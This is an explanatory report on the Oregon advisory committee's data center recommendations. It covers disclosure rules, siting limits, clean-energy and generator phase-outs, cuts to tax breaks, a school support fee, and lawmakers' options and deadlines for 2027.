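The committee originally had until mid-September to produce a cost-benefit analysis of data centers in Oregon. Instead, it published 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions" with no distinct policy recommendations. Kotek had changed the assignment, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). She asked the members to summarize their findings for the public and send her recommendations by the end of the year.

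The new schedule spared Kotek from accepting or rejecting recommendations during the campaign, but it also had a practical justification. On 31 July, Wirkkala and colleagues still described all their economic results as preliminary, with technical documentation to follow. Companies' secrecy had also left large gaps in what the committee knew about their operations. A cost-benefit analysis in early September would have relied on provisional estimates of the benefits and incomplete records of the costs.

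The members did agree that Oregon needed closer oversight and a central source of information on each data center's type, water and energy use, and tax breaks. They counted about 9,000 acres of proposed development, much of it in rural areas or on the edges of cities. That is more than four times the roughly 2,100 acres data centers now occupy, though many proposals may never go ahead.

The committee described most of Oregon's data centers as small, "non-AI-oriented facilities" that store data, process payments or stream content. This seems to conflict with ECOnorthwest's inventory, in which 67 of the 111 operating facilities were hyperscale. The committee and ECOnorthwest probably used different definitions. Of 31 data centers that companies were trying to site, the committee classed eight as hyperscale.

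The members had also become more concerned about water, which they had dismissed as a problem on 4 August. In September they wrote that data centers were competing with irrigation for supplies that were already overallocated in some places. They still considered water quantity a bigger issue than water quality, although environmental groups worried about long-lasting synthetic chemicals in the wastewater.

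#### The public comments

By September, the committee had received more than 700 written comments and heard about nine hours of testimony. Roughly 90% of commenters opposed data centers, and they mentioned utility costs more often than any other concern. Most comments came from the Portland area, and relatively few came from the eastern counties with the most development.

People who dislike a project are more likely to write to a committee about it, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of public opinion. The comments better show what opponents care about. Electricity bills were their top concern, although the POWER Act had already raised data centers' rates in PGE's territory.

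News From The States reported in August that the committee planned to take more comments at a final public meeting on 23 September. The committee instead used an online form, which stayed open for 45 days, until 24 October. Its published list of meetings ends on 4 August, so the public seems to have had no chance to watch the members debate their final recommendations.

### Secrecy and disclosure

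The committee used stronger language in December. It still credited data centers with bringing income and investment to Oregon, but warned that demand for online services could consume the state's resources "at a scale and speed that are both unprecedented and unsustainable" (McNamara, *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*, 2026).

The committee recommended barring public bodies and officials from signing nondisclosure agreements "that conceal public resource impacts". This is narrower than the complete ban described in The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). Under the committee's wording, a city could probably still agree to keep a company's server designs private, but not its water use.

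The effect on existing agreements is less clear. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an agreement that renews automatically, such as those Amazon has with Umatilla and its neighbors, counts as a new one when it renews. They would also have to decide whether confidentiality can continue after an agreement is canceled.

The committee also wanted to end anonymous filings under business names by requiring developers, owners and operators to identify their ultimate parent company and its registered headquarters in every permit application, land-use filing and request for a tax break. In Hillsboro's multi-tenant buildings, this would reveal the landlord but might not reveal the companies whose servers are inside, unless lawmakers counted those tenants as operators.

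Companies would report each month how much water they took in, consumed and returned as wastewater, and would forecast their long-term demand. The committee also proposed disclosure of electricity demand, peak capacity, backup generation, and the value and length of tax exemptions. A new Oregon Data Center Office, paid for by the industry, would monitor data centers, and the state would publish information on a dashboard.

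### Farmland, clean power and generators

The committee recommended prohibiting data centers on the two most valuable classes of farmland, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy, Farmland Loss* (2026). On 2 December, the outlet described a second siting rule as a 1,500-foot "review zone" around homes and schools, but two days later it described the rule as a required 1,500-foot buffer between data centers and neighborhoods, schools and churches.

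A buffer would rule out a project, whereas a review zone would mean closer scrutiny and might not exclude any land. A 1,500-foot circle around a single house covers about 162 acres, roughly four times the size of a standard 40-acre data center site, so a strict buffer could exclude a lot of industrial land near a city.

New data centers would have to use clean energy, and existing ones would switch to it over four years. The rule's effect depends on how the state measures compliance. If a company only had to match its yearly electricity use with purchases of wind and solar power, it could still draw on gas-fired plants at night. A rule that required a match in every hour would be much harder to meet.

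By 2028, operators would have to run their backup generators on renewable diesel, a fuel made from fats and plant oils that works in ordinary diesel engines. They would have to phase out diesel generators altogether by 2029. Oregon's data centers had 2,482 large generators in July, so operators would have to replace more than 800 a year to finish in three years. Verrus's planned data center in Salem, which would use batteries for backup, would already comply.

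Large data centers would also help pay for grid upgrades and reduce their power use when regional demand spiked. Co-chair Margaret Hoffmann said when presenting the report to legislators on 3 December, "I cannot overstate the energy footprint of potential data center development here". The committee also recommended planning for what happens to a data center after its owner stops using it.

### Half the tax break or half the time?

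Reports differ on whether the committee wanted to halve the incentives or their duration. McNamara reported a 50% reduction in current incentives for all future data center development, along with separate limits on their duration and scope. On 2 December, The Portland Focal also described a 50% cut in the tax breaks, but on 4 December it reported that the committee wanted to halve their duration.

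McNamara's account, the most detailed, treats the 50% cut and the limit on duration as separate recommendations. The committee therefore likely wanted to halve the amount of each exemption and also shorten it, without setting a 50% target for its length. Members proposed basing the length on the property's expected life, so that the property would still have some taxable value when the exemption ended.

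The difference could be worth millions of dollars to a company. Suppose a data center has a full exemption for 15 years and would otherwise owe $10 million in property tax in the first year. The table compares the total tax exempted if the bill stays the same and if it falls by $500,000 each year as equipment loses value:

| Exemption | Constant bill | Falling bill |
|---|---|---|
| Full, for 15 years | $150 million | $97.5 million |
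| Half, for 15 years | $75 million | $48.75 million |
| Full, for 7.5 years | $75 million | $62.75 million |
| Half, for 7.5 years | $37.5 million | $31.4 million |

If the company's tax bill falls over time, halving the duration of the exemption costs the company less than halving the amount, because it keeps the full exemption in the early years, when the exemption is worth most. Halving the amount would bring local governments more money, starting in the first year.

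The committee also wanted the exemption to cover only a data center's original computers, not their replacements. Servers last only a few years, so a 15-year exemption can cover several generations of equipment. The Portland Focal pointed out that the change could reduce the value of the tax breaks by much more than the headline 50%.

None of this would quickly recover the $450 million a year that data centers now avoid, because the cut applies to future development. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the ten data center projects with approved but unused long-term rural exemptions count as future development.

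### The school support fee

The committee recommended that data centers with tax breaks pay schools a 30% fee. McNamara described the fee as 30% of the property tax a company would owe without an incentive program, while The Portland Focal described it as 30% of the exempted tax. These amounts are the same if the exemption is full but differ if it is partial.

A company with a full exemption from a $10 million tax bill would pay schools $3 million under either description. If the state halved the exemption, the company would owe $5 million in ordinary tax plus a school fee. The fee would be $3 million if the 30% applied to the whole bill, or $1.5 million if it applied only to the exempted half.

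The smaller fee better fits the stated purpose, which the Portland Focal reported was to replace what schools would have collected without the tax break. By Wiser's estimate, about a third of the exempted tax would otherwise have gone to schools, or $3.3 million of a $10 million bill. With a half exemption, schools would get about $1.7 million of the ordinary tax. A $1.5 million fee would bring their total close to $3.3 million, while a $3 million fee would give them more than they would get with no exemption.

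The fee would fill gaps in the current programs. Oregon Revised Statutes § 285C.405, in the version current through the 2024 session, requires a company in a long-term rural zone to pay a school support fee only after the fifth year of its exemption. In the Strategic Investment Program, Gorman told the committee, the community service fee goes to local taxing districts other than schools. If the new fee applied from the first year, a rural data center with a full exemption and a tax bill of $10 million a year would pay schools $15 million over the first five years, when the statute now requires no school support fee.

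### Moratoriums and local authority

Neither McNamara nor The Portland Focal reported a recommendation for or against a moratorium. That is consistent with Hoffmann's statement in August that a moratorium was not part of the committee's assignment. In December, she told The Portland Focal that Oregon needed to send the industry "a clear market signal" about the standards it must meet to develop in the state, which implies that she expected companies to keep building.

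Under the reported recommendations, cities and counties could still use tax breaks to negotiate community benefits, but the exemption they could offer would be smaller. They could no longer approve data centers on the best farmland or promise to keep a project's use of public resources secret. None of the reported proposals would allow longer local moratoriums, shorten the 45-day notice to the state or stop developers from filing applications before a pause begins.

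For eastern Oregon, the tax proposal is a much bigger change than HB 4084. In March, Senator Mike McLane complained that disputes in the Willamette Valley were affecting people east of the mountains, the Portland Tribune reported. His complaint was weak then because HB 4084 did not change the long-term rural exemption. A 50% cut for all future data centers would affect the east most, since companies there receive the largest exemptions. Hoffmann acknowledged to lawmakers that the industry's jobs and tax benefits are mainly in central and eastern Oregon.

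### The options for 2027

More than a dozen legislators, mostly Democrats, had drafted or backed data center proposals by 23 November, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026). Kotek had promised her own bill but had not released details. Some lawmakers expected the process to take much longer than the 60 days she had given them.

Representative Willy Chotzen, a Portland Democrat who is coordinating proposals in the House, said voters wanted "bold action". The proposals fall into several groups, which lawmakers could combine:

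| Option | Main supporters | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year moratorium | Golden and three other legislators, progressive winners in Washington County | Existing data centers' tax breaks, water use and generators |
| Siting, energy and disclosure rules | The advisory committee | New construction that meets the rules |
| Smaller tax breaks or new taxes | The advisory committee, Wise, Wiser, 1000 Friends of Oregon | New construction that is profitable without full exemptions |
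| Local choice | Morrow County officials | Different rules in each city and county |

#### A time-limited moratorium

The November elections strengthened support for a moratorium. For *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co*, Brannan (2026) interviewed five winning candidates skeptical of data centers, including Senator-elect Myrna Muñoz. The group's main goal at the state level is a three-year moratorium while lawmakers study the industry and write legislation.

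Brannan also wrote that 66% of Oregonians wanted cities to ban data center construction. The DHM Research question behind that figure was about a temporary halt and did not mention cities, so the figure is not direct evidence of support for a ban.

A three-year moratorium is now harder to justify purely as time for study, because the committee has given lawmakers detailed proposals they lacked in August. A better argument is that a new office needs time to hire staff, collect monthly data and write rules. A moratorium that ended when those rules took effect, or after three years at most, would meet that need.

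#### Siting, energy and disclosure rules

Many legislators' ideas overlap with the committee's, including requiring companies to disclose water and power use, ending nondisclosure agreements for projects still in planning, and requiring clean energy and battery backup. Amazon has already committed to stop using nondisclosure agreements, so that proposal may meet less resistance than a deadline for replacing diesel generators.

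The committee's four-year transition to clean energy would apply to existing campuses around Boardman and Hermiston, unlike a halt on new construction. New siting rules would generally not apply even to pending projects, because Oregon's goalpost rule holds applications to the standards in effect when they were filed, so developers have a reason to file this winter.

#### Tax changes

Conservation and tax groups want lawmakers to go further than the committee. After its presentation, Sam Diaz of 1000 Friends of Oregon urged lawmakers to eliminate data centers' tax breaks and spend the money on public infrastructure that would create more jobs, such as high-speed rail.

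In June, Wiser had also asked the committee to end all property tax breaks for data centers in 2027. She argued that Oregon would still be the best place on the West Coast for the industry. She also wanted to end a separate program that exempts some companies in rural counties from state income tax for ten years. She said Apple, Amazon and Facebook have used it. The reported recommendations deal only with property tax and would leave that program unchanged.

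Some lawmakers want to add taxes on equipment purchases or on energy and water use. Representative Lamar Wise, a Portland Democrat, said Oregon needed to "tax the crap out of data centers". Taxes on energy or water could raise money from existing facilities without canceling exemptions that local governments have already granted. A tax on equipment would raise money from them more slowly, as operators replaced their servers.

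The committee wanted to keep some tax breaks so that local communities would have something to bargain with. This makes sense if a company might otherwise build elsewhere. If it would build in Oregon anyway, as Wiser believes, the community is giving up tax revenue and then negotiating to get part of it back.

#### Continued local choice

The Legislature could also leave the decision to cities and counties, as Morrow County's officials prefer. Kotek's August policy would then become permanent, and the 1980 statute would still limit every local pause.

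The committee's approach comes close to combining state standards with local choice. The state would set minimum terms, and local officials would decide whether to accept projects that meet them. This approach would probably not satisfy Umatilla, which wants permits to resume now, or the groups that want a statewide halt.

### When the pauses end

The order on state land also covers state buildings, and Baumhardt (2026), in *Kotek pauses data centers on state land*, reported it as a one-year pause. In fact, it lasts less than ten months. Most of the other pauses also end during the session or soon after it:

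| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Woodburn's moratorium ends unless the council extends it |
| 19 January | The legislative session begins |
| Around 19 March | Kotek's deadline for a data center bill |
| Late May | Latest end of Hillsboro's moratorium with a single extension |
| Late June | Latest likely end of the session |
| 1 July | The order on state land ends |
| July | The pause on air and water permits ends |
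| Late September | The pause on standard enterprise zone exemptions ends, if the session runs to late June |

Even if lawmakers met Kotek's March deadline, they would also have to make the law take effect quickly for new rules to be in force by July.

The committee's proposal to halve future exemptions gives companies a strong reason to seek the still-available long-term rural exemptions and Strategic Investment Program deals before the law changes. In the earlier example with a constant $10 million bill, a company that secured a full 15-year exemption would save $75 million more than one that received half. Companies will probably ask lawmakers to protect exemptions approved before the change, as HB 4084 did. Lawmakers could discourage a rush by setting an earlier cutoff date for approvals.
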